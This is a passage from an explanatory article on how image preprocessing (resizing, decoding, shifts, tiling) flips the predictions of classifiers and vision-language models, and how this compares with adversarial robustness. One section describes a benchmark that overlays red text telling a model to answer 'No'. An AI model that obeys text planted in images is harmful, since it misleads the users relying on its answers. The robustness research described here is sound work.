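The last network, designed to withstand circular shifts, was the most stable by every measure, but its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.1% for DINOv2. The embeddings changed much more often than the labels, so a search engine or duplicate finder that compares embeddings directly could be more sensitive to such shifts than a classifier built on the same network.

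Vision transformers have few shrinking layers, but the first one is severe. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's position, which ties the features to a place in the frame. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch to the next, so the attention step compares patches whose contents have changed.

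Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the XCiT transformer to avoid these problems. Their version shrinks the image gradually, filtering before each reduction and around the thresholds. Its attention step first sums products of features over all positions. These sums stay the same if the features move together, so the output moves with the image. The table gives flip rates for random circular shifts on ImageNet. The middle row shows the method of choosing positions by content, adapted to the same transformer.

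| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Flip rate, whole-pixel shifts | Flip rate, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Positions chosen by content | 81.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The half-pixel column is more relevant to preprocessing because resizers that use different grids can shift a picture by a fraction of a pixel, as the corner-based grid did to the dog photo. A network that gives the same prediction under every whole-pixel shift can still change it when the picture moves by half a pixel.

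Aliasing explains why shifts and small changes of scale matter, and why they matter more in deeper layers. It does not explain why swapping red and blue lowers accuracy by 11 to 14 points, since the swap leaves every pixel in place. It also does not explain why the same resizer affected the six ResNet-50s in the *SysNoise* resizer comparison differently, since they had identical strides.

### Networks fit the images they were trained on

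Training adjusts the weights only for the images that the training pipeline produces. Developers include random crops so that the network learns to ignore position, but Azulay and Weiss found that this worked only for pictures that resembled the training pictures. They scored each test picture by its similarity to its ten closest training pictures. In the same crop test, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical pictures, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographers tend to center the subject and fill the frame with it, so a picture of a distant dog in a cluttered room is unusual. Zhang's blurred networks showed the same pattern, with up to 20% of predictions changing for unusual pictures.

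The mismatch can be present even when everyone follows the instructions. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) noticed that the standard ImageNet recipe shows objects at different sizes in training and testing. In training, the software picks a random region that covers between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges or shrinks it to 224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole picture to 256 pixels and cuts out the middle 224. If the training region's side is a fraction σ of the picture's side, then for a square picture

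size in testing / size in training = σ · 256 / 224

The average of σ is about 0.71, so objects in test images are on average only about 0.8 times as large as in training. This leads to a numerical prediction. Enlarging the test images by 1/0.8, from 224 to 280 pixels, should restore the size the network learned and raise accuracy. Touvron and colleagues enlarged the whole test image and the crop in proportion, which kept the framing the same, and got these results from one ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels:

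| Test size in pixels | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best size was 288 pixels, close to the predicted 280. Larger images also contain more detail, which may account for part of the gain. But accuracy fell beyond 320 pixels, and it should have kept rising if detail were the only cause.

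Accuracy also falls because image size affects the values that reach the final layer. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last feature map before choosing a class, and the map's size depends on the input. At 224 pixels, the map has 49 positions and 0.5% of the averages are exactly zero. At 64 pixels, it has four positions and 29.8% are zero, so the final layer receives values unlike those it was trained on. Retraining only the final layer and the last normalisation step for larger images raised the best accuracy to about 79%, at 384 pixels.

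These results show that the documented preprocessing does not always give the best accuracy. A deviation can help if it brings the images closer to what was most common in training, which may explain some of the changes from wrong to right predictions in paired comparisons.

### Which details does a network use?

Training can also make a network depend on the sharpness of its training images. A picture is a sum of patterns that range from coarse to fine, and their fineness is called spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Resizers differ mainly in whether they remove the highest frequencies or let some of them turn into false patterns at lower frequencies.

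Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how much information each range of spatial frequencies contains. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with most frequencies removed. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was above 30%. With only the highest left, the pictures were almost invisible to people, but accuracy was above 50%. Because such detail is useful for classification, training on ordinary pictures does not teach a network to ignore it.

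Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive networks are to different frequencies by adding a faint wave pattern to images, one frequency at a time and always with the same total strength, and recording the error rate. Normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noisy images made them much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

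*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures the same property directly from the gradient. It proves that splitting the gradient into frequencies gives the network's sensitivity to each frequency of the input. The term g·d in the margin formula can also be split into one contribution from each frequency, so a preprocessing difference has little effect if it falls in frequencies to which the network is insensitive. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers, the pattern of sensitivity was similar from image to image and depended on the dataset, the training method and the design of the network. The similarity across images supports the idea that a resizer can push many margins in the same direction, although the paper used the gradient of the training error, not of the margin.

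Frequency alone is not enough to predict the outcome, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog. This made the network less sensitive to low-frequency patterns but worse at handling fog. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the normally trained network. Fog lowers contrast in a structured way that random noise does not reproduce.

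### Why does crude resizing make a network more tolerant?

If networks fit their training images, each one should do best, or nearly so, with the resizer used in its training, as five of the six ResNet-50s in the *SysNoise* comparison did. But this idea doesn't predict that networks trained on smooth images would be hurt far more by nearest-pixel resizing than networks trained on nearest-pixel images were by smooth resizing.

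The frequency results suggest a possible reason. Copying the nearest pixel makes fine detail unreliable, because a thin line may survive, break up or vanish depending on where it falls on the grid. A network trained on such images may learn to give fine detail less weight, much as noise training reduces sensitivity to high frequencies, and so lose little accuracy on smooth images. A network trained on smooth images has learned only from reliable fine detail, so false patterns from a crude resizer can cause errors. Of the six networks, the one trained with OpenCV's bilinear function had the highest accuracy with its least favourable resizer (75.2%). That function smooths slightly but lets some aliasing through, so the network may have learned from both kinds of image.

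This explanation is plausible but untested, and one result in *SysNoise* counts against a simple version of it. Training ResNet-50 with several popular methods of distorting the training images generally reduced the loss from changing the decoder but increased the loss from changing the resizer. So making fine detail less reliable in some general way is probably not enough, and the distortions may have to resemble those of a real resizer. A direct test would compare the gradients of the smooth-trained and nearest-trained networks at each frequency to see whether the nearest-trained network is less sensitive to fine detail.

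## How does this differ from robustness to adversarial attack?

Research on adversarial attacks looks for any small change that makes a network fail, including changes that no ordinary program would produce. Let *x* be an image with correct class *y*, and let f(x) be the network's first choice. The network is adversarially robust at *x*, for a size limit ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

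Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ2 size is the length of the change, calculated the same way as the gradient's length. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value by up to eight grey levels.

Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run attacks. A common one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the network's error fastest, while staying within the size limit. If this attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The standard defence, adversarial training, teaches the network to correctly classify training images that have been altered by an attack.

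Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare this definition with one for corruptions, which replaces "every change" with the probability that the network is right on a randomly drawn corrupted image. Ordinary preprocessing differences fit the second definition better.

| | Adversarial attack | Ordinary preprocessing difference |
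|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change? | Someone who wants an error | Nobody; it follows from software, hardware or settings |
| Which case counts? | The worst change allowed | The changes that real pipelines make |
| What limits the change? | A size limit | What working decoders, resizers and cameras produce |
| What does a failure mean? | An attacker could cause an error | Ordinary users get a different answer |

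A robust accuracy of 40% does not mean that 60% of users' photos get wrong answers, and a flip rate of 1% between two decoders is almost no help in predicting how the network would perform against an attacker.

### How much smaller is the worst change?

In the linear margin model, a change δ moves the margin *m* by about g·δ, where *g* is the margin's gradient. An attacker gets the most out of a given length by pointing δ directly against the gradient. The shortest change that lets the runner-up catch up therefore has length

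m / ‖g‖

Random noise with standard deviation *s* in each of the *n* input values flips an image with probability Φ(−m / (s‖g‖)). This equals 2.3% when s = m / (2‖g‖). The noise has a length of about s√n, so noise that flips 2.3% of equally confident images has length

(√n / 2) · m / ‖g‖

For 224 by 224 colour images, *n* is 150,528, and the noise is about 194 times as long as the shortest adversarial change. The two photos from the margin example, both with ‖g‖ = 0.02 per grey level, give these lengths:

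| | Unsure image, m = 0.02 | Confident image, m = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest adversarial change, in grey levels | 1 | 15 |
| Noise that flips 2.3% of such images | 194 | 2,910 |
| The same noise, per colour value | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Noise of 7.5 levels is visible as grain. The adversarial change to the confident image averages 0.04 levels per value, which is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit file, so an attacker who must supply a file would need a somewhat larger change.

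The calculation assumes that the margin falls linearly until the answer flips, that only one rival class matters, and that the noise is independent and equally strong in every input value. Ordinary software differences violate the last assumption. If the cosine of the angle between a difference and the most harmful direction is *c*, the difference must be 1/*c* times as long as the shortest adversarial change to flip the answer. With *c* = 0.01 the factor is 100, about half the factor of 194 for noise.

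Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n relationship also holds for curved boundaries between classes, as long as the curvature is small enough. They also showed that if an attacker can combine only *k* randomly chosen directions, the shortest successful change is √(n/k) times as long as it is for an unrestricted attacker. An attacker with 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times as long. On two ImageNet classifiers, the measured lengths were on average within 4% of this prediction. Even a limited search thus greatly reduces the size of the change needed to cause an error, but a company that changes its decoder is not searching for errors.

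Ford and colleagues ran the argument in the other direction, from errors in noise to the nearest adversarial change. If noise with standard deviation *s* causes errors at a rate μ below one half, a linear model has an error at distance

−s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Take the small CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *s* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy image is 5.54 away. Most of the real images they tested came close to this prediction.

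They also applied a theorem showing that, for any network, linear or not, at least half of the noisy versions of an image lie within that same distance of an error. A network that misclassifies some noisy images by chance therefore cannot resist small attacks on most of them. They concluded that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two forms of the same phenomenon.

The theorem covers Gaussian noise, not decoders or resizers, and one of the researchers' experiments shows how much this matters. They trained the classifier Inception-v3 on noisy images and tested it on the Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C, first with the noise added in memory and then with the benchmark's published JPEG files.

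| Network | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Training on noisy pictures | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Light JPEG compression cut the benefit of noise training from 27.2 points to 3.7. At the strongest noise level, accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly tell the compressed images from the uncompressed ones. The network had learned to handle independent noise, and compression slightly changed the noise's pattern.

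### Does adversarial training help with ordinary differences?

*SysNoise* contains the most direct test. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and a RegNetX-3.2GF, another convolutional network, and then changed the deployment software as before. Both lost more accuracy than the same networks trained normally on 80% of the types of difference, and the losses from changing the decoder or resizer were much larger. Yet adversarial training reduced the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across pipelines from 1.07 to 0.42 points, while lowering its accuracy on unaltered images by 19.2 points.

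These results can both be true, because a drop is measured from the training pipeline, while a standard deviation measures how far the pipelines differ from one another. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| Network | Training pipeline | Three other pipelines | Average drop | Standard deviation of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 76.0, 75.0, 74.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
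| Adversarially trained | 57.0 | 55.4, 55.0, 54.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The second network loses more accuracy when it leaves its training pipeline, but the loss is about the same whichever other pipeline it moves to. Something similar may have happened in *SysNoise*, which measures accuracy drops relative to NVIDIA's DALI library but compares spread across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. This is a guess, because the paper does not list the accuracies behind the two standard deviations.

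A small spread means little on its own, since a network that gave every image the same label would have a spread of zero. The ordinary ResNet-50 in *SysNoise* stayed above 74% accuracy with every decoder and resizer. The adversarially trained one probably scored well below that with all of them.

It is unclear why adversarial training made the drops larger. Noise training reduces sensitivity to fine detail, so one might expect adversarial training to help too. One possible explanation is that adversarially trained networks are less confident, so more of their images have small margins.

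Recent studies differ on whether adversarial training helps with ordinary corruptions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares a vision transformer with an adversarially trained version of it on three small-image datasets. The corrupted scores are averages over the ImageNet-C corruptions. Five of the six clean scores below follow from the relative losses published in the paper.

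| Images | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: corrupted | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 68.5% | 64.1% | 52.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.9% | 51.8% | 58.8% | 28.0% |

The adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images in all three datasets, by 10.7 to 23.8 points. It was also less accurate on clean images, and corruption reduced its accuracy slightly less than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 (8.9 points against 9.4), much less on CIFAR-100, and slightly more on Tiny ImageNet. Reporting only these drops could have made adversarial training look successful on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

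Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found a real benefit from adversarial training on four of five medical tasks. On retinal scans, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6% but raised accuracy under corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression from 27.7% to 60.9%. On tissue images, it raised accuracy under corruption from 24.9% to 45.8%. These scores give each class equal weight.

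The starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. The medical networks were trained from scratch on 32 by 32 pixel images, and the accuracy of those without a defence nearly collapsed under corruption, which left a lot of room for improvement. The vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet and kept most of its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images without any defence. Networks in current products mostly resemble the transformer in this respect, so its results are the better guide to them.

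The type of change matters too. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with blur but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe loss of contrast. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures covered with semi-transparent coloured shapes. The networks handled new arrangements of shapes but not new colours.

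Preprocessing can even change which images a robust network classifies better than an ordinary one. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 2,140 ImageNet pictures that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly and an ordinary one did not. After they cropped 2% from the edges and resized the pictures, 738 of these, about a third, left the group and 873 others joined it, so its size barely changed.

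### Where do size limits stop covering ordinary changes?

A network that is robust to every change within a size limit is also robust to every ordinary difference within it, so how much this helps depends on how many ordinary differences are that small. The robust ResNet-50s that Zhang and colleagues used had ℓ2 limits of 0.5, 1 and 3, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For 224 by 224 colour images, a limit of 3 allows an average change of about two grey levels per value, and a limit of 1 allows about two thirds of a level.

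The next table converts differences from earlier sections to the same scale. The last two rows are calculated examples.

| Difference | Typical change per value, in grey levels | ℓ2 limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| libjpeg-turbo to libjpeg 7–9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Accurate to fast JPEG transform | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Pillow bicubic to PyTorch bilinear | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| JPEG quality 75 to 90 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Red raised by 10 levels everywhere | 5.8 | 8.8 |
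| One vertical black-white edge moved by one pixel | 17.0 | 25.9 |

A limit of 3 covers the typical decoder change but not the change of resizer, the colour shift or the moved edge. It also does not cover the 5% of images on which the two groups of JPEG decoders differed most. The comparison is rough because the decoder and resizer figures come from images of other sizes, and shrinking an image after decoding usually reduces the difference.

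An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 also excludes some preprocessing differences, including the red shift, which changes a third of the values by ten levels, and the moved edge, which changes some values by 255. A difference outside the limit may be harmless, as most resizer changes are, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Larger limits reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.2%, while the robust versions scored 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% at limits of 0.5, 1 and 3. A limit large enough to include a one-pixel shift would also allow changes that alter what the picture shows, so the correct answer would not stay the same for every change within the limit.

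Protection is incomplete even within the limit. The adversarially trained vision transformer of Wang, Ding and Wang classified 85.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 43.6% under attack at 8/255. It therefore offers no guarantee for more than half of the images.

### Certifying a transformation instead of a size

Certification proves robustness mathematically instead of inferring it from failed attacks. Several methods certify robustness to a range of settings for an image transformation, such as every brightness shift up to 40 levels, rather than to every pixel change up to a given size.

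Most of them use randomised smoothing. For brightness, the program makes many copies of the image, shifts each by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and lets the network vote. If the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, the result of the vote cannot change for any brightness shift smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 20 levels and *p* = 0.98, this is 41 levels, about five times the usual ℓ∞ limit of eight. The proof can cover such a large change because only one number varies, the brightness, rather than 150,528 independent ones. The proof ignores rounding and clipping. The program estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

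The argument relies on two brightness shifts adding up to one larger shift. Resizing and rotation don't combine this way because both interpolate between pixels, so shrinking an image in two steps generally gives different pixels from shrinking it in one. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method to such cases and certifies all rotations up to 30 degrees either way for half of the test images in a simplified version of ImageNet. *TSS* (2020) covers brightness, contrast, shifts, Gaussian blur and combinations of these. *GSmooth* (2022) adds pixelation and other kinds of blur, with lower certified accuracy, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) adds a type of contrast curve common in photo editing.

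These certificates match the colour and exposure differences between cameras better than a pixel limit does. None of the four methods certifies robustness to a switch from one library's resizer to another's, but there is little need for a proof there, because a team that supports five known pipelines can run all five on its test images and count the predictions that change. A certificate is useful when the range of settings is continuous or the future software is unknown, though the vote requires many runs of the network for each image.

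### Which problem deserves priority?

The argument for starting with attacks is that a worst-case guarantee doesn't require a list of possible changes. It would cover future decoders as well as current ones, provided the difference is small enough. Some systems also face real attackers. Zimmerli and colleagues give the example of content filters, where people who post banned images have a strong reason to look for a version that gets through. Attackers can also exploit preprocessing itself, and *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks on the resizing step.

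The opposing argument is that most people who use a photo app are not trying to fool it. Saxena and colleagues argue that ordinary changes, such as resampling in a preprocessing pipeline, can cause the worst failures without an attacker. *SysNoise* adds that adversarial training can make these failures worse. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, which affects every user. The claim that most failures in deployed systems involve no attacker is plausible, but it rests more on this kind of reasoning than on counts of real incidents.

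Ford and colleagues argue that a network that fails on randomly corrupted images cannot be secure against an attacker either, so developers of defences should test against both corruption and attack. Corruption tests are also far easier to run, because finding the exact distance to the nearest error is computationally intractable in general. None of the failed defences they examined improved accuracy on noisy images, so a corruption test could have exposed them early.

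*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, proposes a compromise that still considers the worst case but limits the attacker to a realistic kind of variation. A generative network first learns that variation, and training then uses the most harmful version of it. The thesis reports accuracy up to 20 to 30 points higher than that of the best conventionally robust classifiers under difficult natural conditions.

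A team that is only changing its decoder or resizer should address ordinary preprocessing differences before adversarial attacks. The alternative decoders and resizers are known and easy to test, and adversarial training increased the performance losses from switching between them in the one benchmark that measured this. A content filter or face-recognition lock needs both kinds of test, because passing one is little evidence of passing the other.

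## Do vision-language models have the same problem?

Vision-language models also change their answers after small changes to an image. They share some weaknesses with classifiers because most of them process the image with a vision transformer. They also have two weaknesses of their own. Many divide an image differently depending on its exact size, and they write their answers piece by piece, so one altered word can change the rest of the answer.

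### From a picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, each represented by a list of numbers. A vision encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers in the same format, called visual tokens. The language model then processes these together with the tokens of the question.

Older models resize every picture to one small square, such as 336 by 336 pixels in LLaVA-1.5, which blurs small print. Newer models use more tokens for larger pictures, and *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing so. Native-resolution models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL keep the picture close to its original size and produce a larger grid of tokens. Tile-based models such as InternVL-2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision cut a large picture into tiles and process each tile separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole picture.

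Both methods have to round, because a grid cannot have 22.5 rows. Suppose a native-resolution model resizes a picture so that both sides are multiples of 32 pixels, rounding halves up, and then makes one token from each square of 32 by 32 pixels. A picture 960 pixels wide and 719 high is resized to a height of 704, which gives 22 rows of 30 tokens. A picture one pixel taller is resized to a height of 736 and gets 23 rows. This moves the top of the twelfth row from about 360 pixels down the original picture to about 344, so a line of print that fitted inside one row may straddle two.

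The number of tiles can change even more abruptly. If no tile may exceed 448 by 448 pixels, a picture of 896 by 896 needs four tiles and a picture of 897 by 896 needs six. Real models have their own tile sizes and rounding rules, but their tile counts can jump in the same way. A model's visual configuration is the way it divides a picture of a given size into tiles and tokens, and a configuration boundary is a size at which that division changes.

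### One pixel across a boundary

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, a September 2026 study, includes a photo with the number 24 below the name "Lopez". Changing the photo's height by one pixel made MiniCPM-V-4.5 split it into two tiles instead of four, and the model's answer changed from 24 to 1.

The researchers tested seven models on questions about everyday photos (VQAv2), text in photos (TextVQA), documents (DocVQA) and charts (ChartQA). They compared one-pixel resizes that cross a boundary with nearby ones that do not. The table shows how many more answers switched between right and wrong when a resize crossed a boundary, averaged over the four benchmarks.

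| Model | Extra correctness flips, in points | Images per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.76 | 512 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.18 | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.27 | 256 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.88 | 512 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 5.52 | 512 |
| InternVL3-8B | 10.47 | 22–95 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.06 | 22–95 |
| Average | 5.59 | |

The InternVL samples are very small. InternVL3's excess of 9.09 points on charts is two images out of 22, and none of its four results differs clearly from zero. Without the two InternVL models, the average is 4.92 points. For the other five models, 17 of the 20 results have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so the effect is well established. The effect was larger for documents (7.32 points) and text in photos (6.62) than for everyday photos (3.84).

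These figures apply only to pictures whose size is next to a boundary. Under the invented rule above, about 1 in 32 one-pixel changes in height would cross a boundary. Larger differences cross boundaries much more often, for example when one app shrinks photos to 1,000 pixels and another to 1,100.

In four of the models, changing only the configuration caused 3.56 to 7.93 points more correctness flips than changing only the image. Most of the extra instability therefore seems to come from the new arrangement of tiles and tokens.

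Forcing both pictures in a pair into the same configuration made the answers more consistent, but its effect on accuracy varied by model. With the larger configuration, disagreement fell by 4.1 to 7.4 points. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for MiniCPM, which used 38% more visual tokens, and by 2.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT, which used 24% more, but did not change for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Can the model still read the answer?

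A model might fail after a configuration change because the text has become illegible. To check, the researchers collected 300 errors that disappeared when they changed only the configuration. They gave the model the same visual tokens that had led to each error, but asked it to read out a particular part of the picture, sometimes with a hint about where to look. In 178 cases (59.3%), it transcribed the correct answer in full, so the information had reached the language model, which had failed to use it.

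In a further experiment on LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers blocked the text tokens' access to the region containing the answer. Under the configuration that gave correct answers, this changed 82.1% of the answers, after subtracting the effect of blocking an equally large region elsewhere. Under the configuration that gave wrong answers, it changed only 38.5%. When the model was instructed to read, blocking had about the same effect under both configurations (71.8% and 74.4%). The researchers conclude that a configuration change can weaken the link between the question and the relevant part of the picture. But the first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wrong answer such as "1" probably came from elsewhere in the picture.

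Asking the model to check its answer corrected 18.5% of the 178 errors. Adding prompts that directed the model to the right place and prompts that made it transcribe before answering raised the total to 82.6%, and adding help from the correct annotations raised it to 97.2%. These totals count an error as corrected if any one of the prompts worked. A real user would not know which prompt to trust, and the researchers describe reliable automatic correction as unsolved.

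### Accuracy at different sizes

*Res-Bench* covers a much wider range of sizes. It contains 1,200 questions about large pictures, each shrunk to 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. Shrinking to the smallest sizes corrupts the pictures, because print and other details disappear.

The benchmark's main stability score adds up every rise and fall in accuracy between neighbouring image sizes. By this score, native-resolution models were less stable than tile-based ones. But the score also penalises a model for improving when the picture is sharper. The last column of this table counts only the falls in accuracy as the picture grew.

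| Model | Method | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | All changes, in points | Falls only, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 36.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 36.9% | 57.3% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 42.0% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Tiles | 40.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiles | 36.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0 |

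Most of the apparent instability is improvement from more detail. Kimi-VL's scores had smaller drops than LLaVA-OneVision's, although Kimi-VL uses the supposedly less stable method. The largest single drop was 2.1 points, when Qwen2.5-VL's images grew from 1,008 to 1,120 pixels. That is about 25 fewer correct answers overall, and chance could explain part of the difference.

The researchers also added blank borders to small pictures, which increases the number of tokens without adding information. Padding 448-pixel pictures to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, but padding them to 1,344 pixels lowered it to 52.5%. The model tested was probably Qwen2.5-VL, since its scores match the unpadded ones. In another experiment, further training of the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pictures of mixed sizes raised its average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.8% but barely improved its stability score,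 from 0.224 to 0.220.

### Shifts, borders and slight rescaling

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya measured how often individual answers change. They made 27 versions of each picture in NaturalBench, a set of simple but deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photos. Depending on the model, 4–9% of the versions changed the answer, and 23–52% of the pictures had at least one version that did.

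Some of these versions are not benign, because they tilt the picture by 30 degrees or have red text across the middle, such as an instruction to answer "No". GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 93% of pictures, but the red text alone accounts for 92%. The next table leaves out the tilted and red-text versions. Where it gives two figures, the first is the share of versions that changed the answer and the second is the share of pictures with at least one change.

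| Model | Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | Border added or cropped, up to 16 pixels | Scaled to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6%, 17% | 7%, 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8%, 24% | 8%, 21% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4%, 11% | 4%, 11% | 2% |
| InternVL | 5%, 14% | 5%, 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 8%, 19% | 8%, 18% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7%, 17% | 7%, 17% | 6% |

The last column fits the results on visual configuration. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to the same square, so a copy at 90% of the size reaches its encoder almost unchanged. The Qwen models keep pictures near their original size, so the copy gets a different grid of tokens. When Rosenfeld and colleagues put a border around the smaller copy to bring it back to the original dimensions, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose to 5%, because the scene was now smaller inside the square. The models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is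 only suggestive.

Some of the changes in output were large. Shifting one picture two pixels to the left changed whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about two monarch butterflies was correct, and the probability of its answer moved far from 50%. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer small model, changed its answer at least once for about 37.6% of pictures across a different set of small changes.

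### How severe are the worst cases?

The largest published accuracy losses come from VLM-RobustBench, a March 2026 benchmark by Saxena and colleagues. They tested 11 models under 133 image changes on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and the harder MMMU-Pro. For all nine models in the main comparison, the worst change on MMBench was the strongest "upsample" setting, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

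According to the paper's appendix, "upsample" enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. The losses were about 2–5 points at a factor of 1.5, 12–19 at 3 and 26–34 at 6. If the model receives the whole enlarged picture, the change does not affect the correct answer, and a factor of 1.5 is an ordinary preprocessing difference. A factor of 6 would be unusual but harmless to a human viewer.

The program may, however, have cropped the enlarged picture. The paper defines every change as producing a picture with the original height and width, which an enlarged picture could regain only by cropping or by shrinking again. Cropping would leave 44%, 11% and under 3% of the scene at the three levels. The paper does not state which method was used, but the size of the losses suggests cropping. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its height and width, which discards almost 98% of its pixels, lowered the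 model families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average. It is hard to see why enlarging a complete picture would lower them by at least three times as much. Saxena and colleagues instead attribute the losses to interpolation artefacts. Until someone settles the question, the 34-point figure should not be quoted as the loss from using a different resizer.

The second-worst change was elastic distortion, clearly a corruption, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At full strength, it lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points.

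In the paper's more surprising result, mild "glass blur", which swaps pixels with their near neighbours and which most people would barely notice, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by only 1.6. (An appendix table gives 4.0 points for darkening in the Qwen models, which cannot be right if the appendix's harmful-flip rates are correct, since these average only 3.1% for the same models.) Stronger glass blur did less damage than mild, perhaps because the extra smoothing hides the swapped pixels. Saxena and colleagues suggest that disturbing the fine structure inside patches harms a vision transformer more than changing the colours does.

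Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the 42 mild settings lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. Across these settings, harmful flips averaged 1.79% and helpful flips 1.05%. Rearranging the colour channels lowered the score by 3.2 points, whereas older classifiers lost 11 to 14 points when Dakkak and colleagues swapped red and blue. This does not prove that newer models handle colour better, because answering multiple-choice questions is a more forgiving test than sorting images into 1,000 categories.

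### Exposure changes in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

The most recent closed models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For their September 2026 benchmark VisFlip, Jung and colleagues took questions from the physics part of M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning, and made the pictures lighter or darker by 0.45 to 0.65 exposure stops. One stop doubles or halves the light, so the brighter versions have about 1.4 to 1.6 times the original brightness. This is a moderate change that many photo apps make automatically, though it could wash out faint grey lines in a diagram on white paper.

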